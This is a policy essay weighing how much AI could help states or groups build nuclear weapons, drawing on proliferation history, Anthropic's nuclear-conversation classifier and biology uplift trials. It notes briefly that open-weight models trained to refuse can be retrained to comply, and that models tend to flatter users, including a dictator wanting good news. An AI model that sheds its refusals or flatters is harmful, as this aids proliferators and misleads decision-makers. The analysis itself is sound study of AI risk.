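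That filter is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. Anthropic built it with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories to separate conversations that may be about developing a nuclear weapon from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, written so that Anthropic's staff could see it without breaking secrecy rules. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations for testing, so the two sides tested the classifier on invented prompts. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

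The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if there were some 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. That is a small sample for estimating the rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a 1 in 11 chance of flagging none of 80. In real use, such a classifier would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

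Once the classifier was running, Anthropic found that it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was in use. But Anthropic has published no error rates for real conversations and no count of genuine attempts to misuse Claude. It hasn't published the warning signs either, which is sensible, since people could use them to avoid detection.

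Even a perfect classifier would reveal little about uplift. The 96 percent figure measures how well Anthropic detects worrying conversations, and a model with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could have an equally good classifier. The classifier is also meant to catch questions about weapons, but much of the work in a state program is ordinary engineering and management.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes plans for shared threat models and evaluations, but says the Forum will publish material only after experts have reviewed it, because publication could itself help or attract malicious people. This is a good reason to keep test questions and answers private, and a detailed score could also show a proliferator which model to use. It is a weaker reason to publish nothing,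 since OpenAI disclosed how many experts had tested o1 and how they had rated it without revealing how to build a bomb, and other companies could do the same.

### What biology has that nuclear testing lacks

For biology, developers have published controlled trials, which directly measure how much a model helps. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. All the participants still made critical errors, and Anthropic warned that a written plan is a much weaker test than real work, but it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards. In a later Anthropic trial of 20 biologists with doctorates, those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Government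 testers have also published results. NIST, the US standards agency, reported how o1 did on biology research questions with and without specialised software. No comparable trial of nuclear work is public, so nobody outside government can say how much AI would help with it, if at all.

### Does testing matter if material is the constraint?

Defenders of the mainstream ranking can reply that such tests would matter little, because a terrorist group could answer all 309 of OpenAI's questions correctly and still have no uranium. If the obstacle is getting material, a high score on a test of knowledge is no reason to worry.

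This reply is mostly right about terrorist groups, as long as their chance of getting nuclear material stays tiny. Whether AI could help them steal it is a separate question, which a nuclear engineering quiz can't test.

The reply is much weaker for states, which can produce the material themselves if their engineers are good enough. It still has some force, because states also need money, equipment and time. But it can't show that AI makes no difference, because nobody has publicly measured how much AI helps with producing material.

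The published tests were poorly suited to measuring how much AI would help a state build nuclear weapons. Engineers in a state program already know what is in the textbooks, or can look it up. AI would help them more by letting the team find faults sooner, make fewer expensive mistakes or manage without a specialist it can't recruit, but neither OpenAI's quizzes nor Anthropic's classifier measured any of this.

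A useful trial might not need secret information. Researchers could give teams of engineers a difficult problem from an ordinary factory, let half the teams use AI, and compare the results. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a partly similar exercise in biology. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three didn't. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The exercise was tiny and had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much AI helped. Still, its central question was whether AI lets competent generalists stand in for scarce specialists, which is also the right question to ask about a weak state program.

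A negative result from a factory trial would be more informative than a positive one. If AI didn't help engineers with an ordinary plant, for which plenty of data is public, it would be unlikely to help much with a secret one. Researchers who found that it did help would still have to find out how much of that benefit would remain in a program that is short of parts and must hide its work.

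## Could AI make uranium enrichment easier to master?

AI could probably save time for a state that has competent engineers and wants to enrich uranium, but nobody has publicly measured how much. Those who think the saving would matter for proliferation rely on four premises:

1. Enrichment is the main barrier to a bomb.
2. Much of that barrier is engineering know-how.
3. AI can supply the know-how or help people acquire it faster.
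4. A small plant is enough.

The argument needs all four, and some of the evidence for one of them counts against another.

### Is enrichment the main barrier?

Most people agree that making nuclear material is usually the hardest part for a beginner, and some therefore don't worry much about AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), for example, describes access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than dangerous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. It suggests that testing the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models.

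But the Forum and the experts it consulted focused on theft and sabotage at civil sites, partly because they couldn't study weapons development in much depth without classified information. Unlike a thief, a state that makes its own material needs to know how to enrich uranium.

Countries can also build nuclear weapons with plutonium instead of enriched uranium. The political scientist Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that North Korea used plutonium in its first nuclear test, in 2006. The centrifuge technology it had obtained from abroad therefore did little to bring that test forward, and an AI model that excelled at enrichment wouldn't have helped much either.

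China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, according to press reports. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the gift hardly sped up the program, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the weapon. This suggests that material is not the only serious barrier, but the evidence is thin because it rests on news reports about a secret program, and Pakistan may have had political reasons to go slowly. Still, American physicists in the 1940s wrongly expected the bomb to be simple once they had the material.

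### How much of the barrier is know-how?

The best evidence comes from the history of the gas centrifuge. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, the nuclear engineer Kemp (2014) argued that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or buying anything covered by export controls. Kemp, a former State Department adviser, used previously secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, the research covered 21 centrifuge programs and included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

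Kemp's explanation is that the centrifuge stayed the same while industry advanced, so the tools needed to make it were the best in the world in the 1950s but ordinary by the 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with very few people and modest technical means, which many or most of today's developing countries could arguably match. Several countries in Kemp's history, such as Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons.

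This history supports the premise about know-how, because small teams with modest equipment could hardly have succeeded if the main obstacle had been money or exotic machinery. But it also weakens the argument about AI, because all these teams succeeded without a language model. If ordinary engineers can develop a centrifuge unaided, AI may save them time but doesn't give them a new ability.

Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that countries which developed a simple centrifuge on their own took two years on average. If AI halved that time, it would save a year. That could matter if other governments were counting on the year to negotiate or to stop the program, but it would not give a hopeless program a good chance of success.

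Beginners may need longer than the two-year figure suggests. It covers only the development of a machine, and a state must then make many good copies and keep them running. Iran's engineers knew that their first centrifuge was a poor design, yet they couldn't test one based on a new design until 2009. Programs that produced a working centrifuge may also have left more records than programs that gave up early, so the historical record would overrepresent successes. If the later stages take longer than the first, AI could save more time there.

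Kemp does recognise that running a research and development program is hard. In the interview with MIT News, Kemp named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held them back. If so, the states that most need help with enrichment need something other than engineering advice. An AI that can explain a centrifuge might not be able to make up for bad management.

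#### When information slowed a program down

The same history includes a case in which more information slowed a program down. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Even with these plans, Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge by Kemp's estimate, three times the average for countries that developed a simple one themselves.

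Montgomery gives several reasons. Urenco had already abandoned the design when Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue the stolen one, then had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to suit it. Iran and Libya inherited the same troublesome design, along with used and broken parts.

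An AI model could likewise recommend a design too sophisticated for a team of beginners to build. Unlike stolen plans, though, it could also answer questions, such as why a designer might have made a certain choice or whether a less ambitious design would suit the team's workshop better. No published trial compares these two effects, so either is easy to exaggerate. But Khan's case does show that the value of technical information depends on who receives it.

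#### Tacit knowledge

The argument that practical skill is a barrier comes mainly from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). The paper argues that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on unwritten knowledge and manual skill that the world could partly "uninvent" the weapons. If all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it.

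Mackenzie and Spinardi take their examples from the early nuclear powers. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Excellent Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

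A lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only cause of the Soviet delay, because the Soviet Union had been devastated by war and had to produce plutonium from scratch. Dennis gives a cleaner example. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first, at Los Alamos. But their first two tests failed, partly because they were trying new designs and partly because they lacked experience. An AI model that had somehow read every secret document would have roughly the same knowledge that Livermore's staff had at the start.

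Most of these cases concern the bomb, so they are weaker evidence about enrichment than people often assume. The closest example in the newspaper article is Iraq, which was unusually successful at buying equipment but then needed time to learn how to run it. Iraq had still not solved all the problems of producing material when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Kemp, who thinks centrifuges are easy, and MacKenzie and Spinardi, who stress how hard it is to transfer skill, can both be right. Skill is hard to pass on in writing, but competent people can redevelop it themselves, and fairly quickly for a basic centrifuge. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A program without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer.

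*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how engineers in Iran's centrifuge program had plenty of written information and all the materials they needed, yet kept losing machines to a fault they couldn't explain. The cause was a small detail of workshop practice. Finding it by trial and error used up a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work.

Carrigan also found that successful nuclear programs almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad in the early years, often to civil laboratories, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and as recently as 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. If AI could replace some of this training, it would remove a bottleneck for countries whose scientists can't easily go abroad. But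 the trainees spent their time abroad working with real equipment alongside experienced people, and AI could replace only the conversations.

### Can AI supply the know-how?

MacKenzie and Spinardi, whom Carrigan quotes, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both know-how that is unwritten only because nobody thought it worth writing down and know-how that is hard to put into words, such as the feel of a tool in the hand. AI can help much more with the first kind, because somebody in another industry may have written down something similar.

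Iran's mysterious fault was of the first kind, since anyone who knew the remedy could state it in a sentence. A current model might well have listed the cause among several possibilities, but the engineers would still have had to check each one on real machines. The model could also have missed the cause, because it relies on what people tell it, and a technician who doesn't know that a habit matters won't mention it.

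The benefit of such help depends on how many faults there are and how long each takes to fix. Suppose a program has 20 faults, one after another, and loses six weeks to each, for a total of 120 weeks, or a little over two years. If AI cut the loss by a third, the program would finish 40 weeks earlier. If the engineers spent most of those six weeks waiting for replacement parts or running long tests, AI would save much less, because its advice could reduce the number of tests they needed but wouldn't shorten each test.

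#### The dispute between Montgomery and Allison and Herzog

Montgomery is sceptical that any new technology will make much difference. A technology has to reach a new user, who must then put it into practice and fit it into a larger program, while other governments try to prevent this. Many programs fail in the middle of that sequence because they lack skilled people, industry or sensible management. Montgomery also thinks AI could help both sides. For instance, it might speed up the development of centrifuge parts, but also help outsiders identify where a state is making centrifuges. The overall effect on proliferation would then be small.

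Allison and Herzog (2025) reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI differs from the hardware this scepticism is based on. Because companies sell general-purpose AI everywhere, most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the military drone force. They also argue that nobody needs to build an AI model specifically for enrichment. Developers want their models to be good at all of mathematics, coding and science because that is profitable, and some of that ability will be useful for weapons.

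The reply is convincing about access to AI but less so about enrichment. Ukraine's drone racers already knew how to fly drones, which was the skill the army needed. Someone who is good at using a chatbot doesn't necessarily know how to run a centrifuge plant. Montgomery's scepticism is mostly about the skill of running a plant, which a state can lack even if it has plenty of skilled chatbot users.

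On the other hand, Montgomery's main case, the Khan network, involved bad plans and broken parts, with no designer at hand to explain them. A team can question an AI model every day, which makes it more like a consultant than a blueprint. The model would lack first-hand knowledge of the plant, but it could still be valuable to a team with nobody else to ask. This is the best reason to think that AI might break the historical pattern.

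Allison and Herzog, citing Almeldein and colleagues (2025), write that language models may guide decisions about how to arrange centrifuges, reprocess spent fuel and model reactors. They also suggest that, in the worst case, leading AI systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. No published trial has tested either claim.

Dennis also suggests that the barrier might fall because what counts as tacit knowledge changes over time. Manufacturers gradually build skill into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine. AI could speed up this process in other fields, especially if it can control machine tools and robots. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI combined with robotics could take over more hands-on tasks, but say teams may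 need new practical skills to work with such systems. A program that replaces skilled workers with advanced equipment would also have to obtain that equipment.

#### Specialised AI and the shortage of data

Useful AI includes more than chatbots. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023), an early article on AI and the production of nuclear material, divides industrial AI into three types. Anomaly detection learns how a machine normally behaves and warns engineers when that changes, so that they can repair it before it breaks. Automated optimisation searches for better settings or designs. Automated discovery finds new solutions on its own, as AlphaFold did when it predicted the shapes of proteins.

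The first two were already common in ordinary industry in 2023, and researchers had published an optimisation study of a centrifuge component as early as 2002. He and Degtyarev thought nuclear programs could readily adopt both if they had the data. An established plant can easily meet that condition because it has years of records of normal operation and past failures. A new plant has few records, and many of those describe machines that never worked properly, so an algorithm would have trouble learning what normal operation looks like.

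General-purpose models partly avoid this problem because they can apply what they have learned about other machines. Bearings wear out and instruments drift in every industry. But the less a fault resembles anything in the public literature, the less this knowledge will help.

He and Degtyarev (2023) expected the most from automated discovery, although they wrote that its use in nuclear science was still at an early stage. AI models have since become far better at long scientific tasks, but the need to check a proposed method in a laboratory has changed less.

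#### What the experts told Shaw and colleagues

The most serious worry in Shaw and colleagues' interviews for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also stems from automated discovery. Several experts feared that AI could help hostile actors use known enrichment methods, find new ones and keep the work secret. Shaw and colleagues raise the possibility of AI-led research into methods that work below industrial scale and are hard to observe. They add that easier enrichment could make it harder to trace a bomb's material to its source after an explosion, which would weaken one deterrent against supplying a terrorist group.

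The 32 interviewees were senior, but the study reports the range of their answers rather than a consensus, and it doesn't give the number who shared the worry about enrichment. None of the six main interview questions mentions enrichment or proliferation, because the study mainly concerned existing nuclear forces. Shaw and colleagues write that they did not focus on how AI could help low-capability groups seeking a weapon. It is somewhat impressive that several experts raised the subject anyway, but they were answering a broad question about risk, so their answers are more like a warning than an estimate.

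A state that wants a bomb may also have little need for a new, less visible method, because one that works already exists and Kemp's history suggests that it is within reach. Developing a new one to avoid detection would take years of uncertain research. That might appeal to a wealthy state with good scientists and a strong fear of being caught, but people who talk about uplift usually have a struggling beginner in mind.

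#### The savings at Centrus

Some commercial evidence suggests that AI is useful in enrichment. In March 2026, Centrus Energy, the only American-owned company then enriching uranium, announced a partnership with the software company Palantir. The companies plan to use AI to produce real-time data on centrifuges, and Centrus said that since late January the work had identified nearly $300 million in "potential cost savings and efficiencies" (Camacho, 2026, *Centrus and Palantir partner on US uranium enrichment*).

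The figure is weak evidence of how much AI would help a beginner. The savings were only potential, identified within about seven weeks, and a Centrus executive promoted the partnership at a Palantir marketing event. The executive also said that the company's paper-based processes had been too slow, so some of the benefit may come from replacing paper with ordinary software, which companies could have done long before the current generation of AI.

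A more basic problem is that Centrus already knows how to enrich uranium. The software helps it make better use of its working centrifuges, experienced staff, suppliers and years of records. A state without a working centrifuge has no such operation to improve. Money is also the wrong measure of uplift, because a company can save a lot of it without gaining any new capability.

The Centrus case is more relevant to a state that has a few working machines and is trying to build a larger plant. Like Centrus, such a state has to keep track of parts, schedules, tests and repairs, and Centrus's experience suggests that poor information can be an obstacle even for professionals. If a weapons program has the same problem, software might help it expand faster. Knowing how many months Centrus saved, and on which tasks, would be far more useful for judging this than a dollar figure.

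### Is a small plant enough?

This premise is the best supported of the four. One weapon takes far less enrichment than a year's fuel for a large power reactor, so Shaw and colleagues conclude that a plant well below industrial scale could be enough for an improvised device or even a small arsenal. Better technology has also made enrichment cheaper, less energy-intensive and easier to hide.

But the plant is small only by the nuclear industry's standards. It still needs uranium, reliable machines, people who can run them, and time. Needing fewer centrifuges than a power company doesn't help a team that can't build one good centrifuge. The comparison shows how much enrichment a weapon takes, but not how hard it is to start enriching.

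If a small, inefficient plant is good enough for a weapons program, the state has less need for AI to improve its efficiency. The best-documented benefits of industrial AI are gains in efficiency, which matter most to companies that compete for customers. A weapons program has no customers and can tolerate wasting electricity, labour and even a good deal of uranium. A small plant also produces less data for training the AI.

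But a state that wants to hide its program has reason to keep the site, workforce and purchases as small as possible, and efficiency helps with all three. So AI might do more to help a state enrich uranium unnoticed than to help it enrich at all. That would fit the worry among Shaw and colleagues' interviewees, and it would also mean that the size of the risk depends on how well inspectors and intelligence agencies use AI themselves.

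#### Laser enrichment

Laser enrichment, which uses precisely tuned lasers to separate uranium isotopes, is a useful test of this reasoning because it could make plants much smaller but is very difficult to develop. Companies want it for commercial reasons. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* reports that American reactors use about 13 million SWU a year, while American plants produce about 4.8 million. Global Laser Enrichment, an American company, finished a large demonstration in 2025 and aims to bring the technology to market by 2030, with a plant in Kentucky that could produce up to 6 million SWU a year.

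NTI cites a 2016 estimate that a laser enrichment plant able to make enough material for at least one weapon a year could take up less space than a basketball court. It would also use less electricity than a centrifuge plant and might reach weapons-grade uranium sooner. Many of the components are also used in medicine, research and manufacturing, which makes suspicious purchases harder to spot.

NTI nonetheless writes that a secret laser program would not be easy, because it requires highly specialised expertise and powerful lasers that many states would struggle to obtain. The technology's history supports this. Developers have worked on the leading method for decades, and a company with American support still has no commercial plant in operation. The basketball court is only the size of a working plant. To get that far, a state would need laboratories and years of effort, including failed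 experiments.

AI could shorten that research. Lasers may suit AI better than centrifuges do in one way, because a computer can quickly try many settings when tuning a complicated optical system. But someone must already have the system and be able to measure the results. A country that lacks both would do better to build centrifuges, which many others have managed with much less. For now, laser enrichment is therefore more realistic for states with advanced industries than for weak ones.

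That could change if the commercial developers succeed. NTI thinks the technology would certainly lower the barrier for a motivated actor. As with the DNA-copying machines in Dennis's example, equipment could let others do work that once required a few specialists. AI might speed this up by helping legitimate companies perfect their product, even if it never answered a proliferator's question. Restrictions on what chatbots may say wouldn't prevent this, so governments would have to rely on controlling who can buy the equipment and on updating safeguards designed for centrifuge plants.

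## Could AI rescue a badly run state weapons program?

States have become slower and less successful at building nuclear weapons, even though the science has spread. All seven states that tried between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten others that have tried since 1970, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, in 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of scholarly reviews, treated the outcome of Iran's program as undecided.

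The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), blames bad management for the decline. He thinks weapons scientists do good work when they have ample resources, control how they work and care about the project, usually out of national pride. Rulers who govern through personal loyalty and favours tend to destroy these conditions by meddling, while professional institutions restrain rulers. China is the main example of success in a poor country. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) recounts that Mao badly wanted the bomb, but General Nie Rongzhen, a gifted manager, was free to run the project and tested a device after about half a decade.

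Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, studied Iraq and Libya for her book *Unclear Physics* (2016) and reached a different diagnosis. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she writes that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi mostly left their scientists alone and had no reliable way to find out what the scientists were doing. The scientists didn't always know what they were supposed to do either. Both rulers had weakened the state to keep power. Saddam split it into competing parts and Gaddafi dismantled it, according to *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, an article from Stanford University's research centre CISAC.

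Management can't explain the whole decline. The NPT came into force in 1970, export controls followed, and most of the later programs were in poorer countries. Some also lacked a strong motive. Brazil, for instance, had less need of a bomb as its relations with its neighbours improved. Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the roundtable, criticizes Hymans for never measuring how much management matters compared with these other factors. But if it matters even moderately, the incompetence of dictatorships has been protecting other governments, and better software might reduce that protection.

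The failures in the two books fall into four groups: missing expertise, bad coordination, political interference and false reports to leaders.

### Missing expertise

Libya had oil money and very few scientists. The regime hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt. Libyan scientists often didn't turn up for work, and the regime couldn't simply fire them because it had so few. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor. Some laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Technicians left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it.

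A current AI model could give sensible advice on all of these faults, since dirty cooling water and unsteady voltage are common in ordinary industry. But the technicians who left the equipment unopened had already diagnosed the problem. They needed somebody to buy and install parts to steady the power supply, and advice wouldn't have done that or brought absent colleagues to work. Much of what looks like missing expertise in Libya was a lack of anyone with the authority and will to fix things.

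AI could more plausibly have helped Yugoslavia. The country trained capable nuclear scientists, but many of them moved to Western Europe, partly through contacts made in peaceful nuclear cooperation. When Tito ordered a bomb after India's test in 1974, too few were left to build one. A model on the state's own computers could still have answered the questions that the missing specialists would have handled, provided that enough engineers had stayed to check the answers and act on them.

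The leaders would have had to let technicians describe their failures frankly to a foreign-made machine, and then fund work based on its advice. Some of that advice would have been bad, and a team with little expertise can't easily tell when a model is wrong, so Iraq, which had competent scientists, could have made better use of one than Libya. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks Hymans underestimates Iraq's shortage of skilled people and the weakness of its industry. Kampani points out that the same regime produced ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons, so its politics alone can't explain why the nuclear program failed. If Kampani is right, technical help might have achieved more in Iraq than Hymans's theory implies.

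### Bad coordination

Iraq's agencies blamed each other for delays, and its nuclear scientists spent days in meetings doing the same. Kampani also blames Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led much of the work. Jafar compartmentalized information, limited contact between colleagues and insisted on an unproven technique when a proven one was available.

AI agents are well suited to some of this. They could maintain one schedule for the whole program, notice when a late part in one workshop was delaying work at a laboratory elsewhere, and compare reports that no official had time to read. They might have questioned Jafar's choice of technique early on, but someone would still have had to overrule him.

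To get these benefits, Saddam would have had to give one system access to every agency's records. That would have created a single place for foreign spies to break into. It would also have undone some of the division between agencies, which hindered their work on centrifuges but protected him by making a coup harder to organize. But a ruler who fears capable officials might be willing to give the coordinating job to software, which has no troops or political ambitions. A personalist regime could then gain some of the benefits of a working bureaucracy without having to build one. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the people who maintained the system would become powerful themselves, but this possibility is the main reason to doubt that future programs will fail as past ones did.

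But bad coordination doesn't always stop a program. Pakistan built the bomb even though, as Montgomery notes, its plutonium and uranium programs competed harmfully and A.Q. Khan worked with little or no oversight. For a program like Pakistan's, AI would have saved time without changing the outcome.

### Political interference

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree most about Iraq after 1987, when Saddam put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, in charge of the weapons program. In a reply to the reviewers, Hymans writes that political control then became "utterly asphyxiating". Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program began to make some progress in those years. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did, and he ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help from abroad. She estimates that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't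 invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Their disagreement matters for AI because a ruler with more information could help the program or harm it, depending on who is right. The CISAC article describes micromanagement as very demanding in states with weak institutions. An AI system that read every laboratory report and summarised them daily for the ruler would make micromanagement much easier. Hymans's theory implies that the ruler would then meddle more and the scientists would do worse, whereas Braut-Hegghammer's implies that the ruler would gain some of the oversight that the state couldn't provide.

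The Iraqi evidence fits Braut-Hegghammer somewhat better. Kampani observes that Saddam took a hands-off approach from 1981 to 1987 and the scientists achieved little. China fits Hymans better, since the bomb project did well while Nie shielded it and ran into trouble when Mao's faction was dominant. Possibly both are right, and scientists need protection from arbitrary orders and someone competent to check their work.

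An AI adviser could recommend leaving the scientists alone, but it couldn't make a ruler follow that advice. Nie could protect his staff because he was a general and a skilled politician. To follow the AI's advice, the ruler would have to accept limits on his own power, and he could switch the AI off instead. Rulers can also accept such limits without AI. Fuhrmann points out that Stalin's Soviet Union ran the second most efficient nuclear project in history, which Hymans attributes to the elite's respect for the project's autonomy.

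### False reports to leaders

In 1985 Iraq's leading nuclear scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, but none of them would tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency. This was a mistake because Kamel ran that agency, and he took over the program as a result. In the autumn of 1990 Kamel told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of getting nuclear weapons, which wasn't true. In Libya, scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s and produced nothing.

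Kampani sees this as the central problem. Political leaders are generalists who can't judge their experts, and the scientific bodies that would normally check the work have no access to a secret weapons program. Bringing in another expert means trusting one more person with the secret, and that person may have friends in the program. A model on an isolated computer could give a technical second opinion without either drawback. It would probably have flagged the phrase "major breakthrough" as unclear. It might also have saved Juan Perón's Argentina from what Kampani calls one of the greatest scientific frauds in modern history.

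Of the four failures, this is the one where the technical obstacles to using AI are smallest, because advising a leader takes no workshop or skilled hands. But the model would depend on the information people gave it. Scientists who sent Saddam false reports could have given the same reports to an AI model, and could have used AI themselves to make them more convincing. Meter readings and purchase records are harder to fake, but the staff under suspicion would often be in charge of them. Models also tend to agree with their users, so a dictator who wanted good news might well get it.

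An AI adviser would have been useful to Saddam only if he had let people report failure without fear and let the adviser contradict his son-in-law. Neither dictator had shown much willingness to make such changes. Braut-Hegghammer said in a talk that neither had made the bomb his top priority, according to a summary by VCDNP, the Vienna centre that published Bajema and Zarka's study. The New York Review of Books likewise says that both were ambivalent about nuclear weapons and always put preserving the regime first.

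Accurate reports could also end a program. Gaddafi spent enormous sums for three decades without getting significantly closer to a bomb. If he had known in 1985 how little progress the program had made, he might have replaced the managers, or given up then instead of in 2003.

### Can weak states absorb AI?

The four failures are examples of what Montgomery calls a lack of absorption capacity. To use a new technology, a state needs money, equipment, a mature organisation, and people who can concentrate on a problem and experiment. The states most eager for outside help are often the least able to use it. Montgomery cites research finding that non-military personalist regimes seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often.

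Foreign assistance is probably the closest precedent for AI advice. States transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, and Montgomery considers the results limited. Hymans argues that well-run programs gain a great deal from foreign help, while badly run ones gain much less and may even suffer. An earlier statistical study by Montgomery supports this. Fuhrmann, whose own research links peaceful nuclear assistance to proliferation, replies that India clearly benefited from such help. He also thinks that Iraq, Libya and Syria would have had a better chance if foreign help had given them more trained people. Hymans counters that India had unusually strong institutions for a developing country. The dispute is unresolved, but both sides accept that well-run programs can benefit from foreign help. On that evidence, AI would help a competent state such as South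 Korea far more reliably than a state with a badly run program like Libya's.

Skilled AI users don't solve the problem of poor governance, even if most states will already have them, as Allison and Herzog reply. Iraq's scientists had the skills to write an honest progress report in 1987 but chose not to.

Allison and Herzog also claim, more boldly, that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design and hide a bomb, citing *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Kaplow and Musto, 2025) among other works. If so, a state could run a smaller program, with fewer people to educate, supervise and keep from emigrating. That would weaken Montgomery's argument considerably, because bad management would do less harm to a program that needs less organisation. Allison and Herzog accept that material and physics would still set limits, however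 good the models became.

AI could also lead to more nuclear states without improving management. If leaders believe that AI has made the bomb easier to build, more of them may try. At the post-1970 success rate of three in ten, ten extra attempts would produce three extra nuclear states. The true number would probably be lower, because a regime that starts a program based on what it has heard about AI is unlikely to be among the better-run ones. But even failed programs can do harm, since they frighten neighbours and may provoke wars.

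### From software projects to physical plants

The best evidence that AI agents can stand in for a large organisation comes from programming. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July 2026 by Jarred Sumner, describes how AI agents translated Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. With one engineer supervising, the agents translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. A team of people would normally need far longer, and would need managers to divide the work and settle disputes. The agents did much of that coordination themselves, which makes the project relevant to states that are bad at coordination.

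A nuclear plant is a much harder project. The old version of Bun already worked, so the agents had an exact standard to compare the new one with, and they could read every line of both. In a plant, much of what agents need to know is the condition of pipes, bearings and people, which they can't observe directly, and a failed test can destroy a machine. Anyone can copy a working program perfectly, but a factory has to build each machine separately, and some will be faulty.

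The people supervising the work matter too. The Bun project had people who understood the software thoroughly and wanted to know about its faults. Libya's nuclear program had few such people, and those in Iraq's program had reason to keep quiet about faults.

Some of the work in a weapons program does resemble Bun, including control software, simulations, accounts and schedules. If such work took up a quarter of a 17-year program, the tasks were done one after another, and agents did that quarter ten times faster, the program would take about 13 years. Saving four years would be a large gain, but even if agents did their share instantly, the rest would still take nearly 13 years. Bajema and Zarka stress that today's AI depends on digital data, which much of Libya's program never produced. Its phones and photocopiers didn't work either, according to Braut-Hegghammer.

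### Open-weight models in state hands

Company safeguards do little to restrain a government that runs its own model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for suspicious conversations and close accounts, but a developer can't do either when its model runs on somebody else's computers. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but a state with competent programmers can retrain it to comply. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, though a state can add its own documents.

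Refusals may matter less to a state than secrecy. Most of the help that Iraq and Libya needed, with schedules, repairs and checking reports, looks like ordinary management, and a commercial chatbot would have no obvious reason to refuse it. But a weapons program that used one would be sending its problems to a foreign company, possibly one that works with American intelligence agencies. An open-weight model removes that risk. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best private ones, but the difference is unlikely to matter much for keeping a schedule or questioning a progress report.

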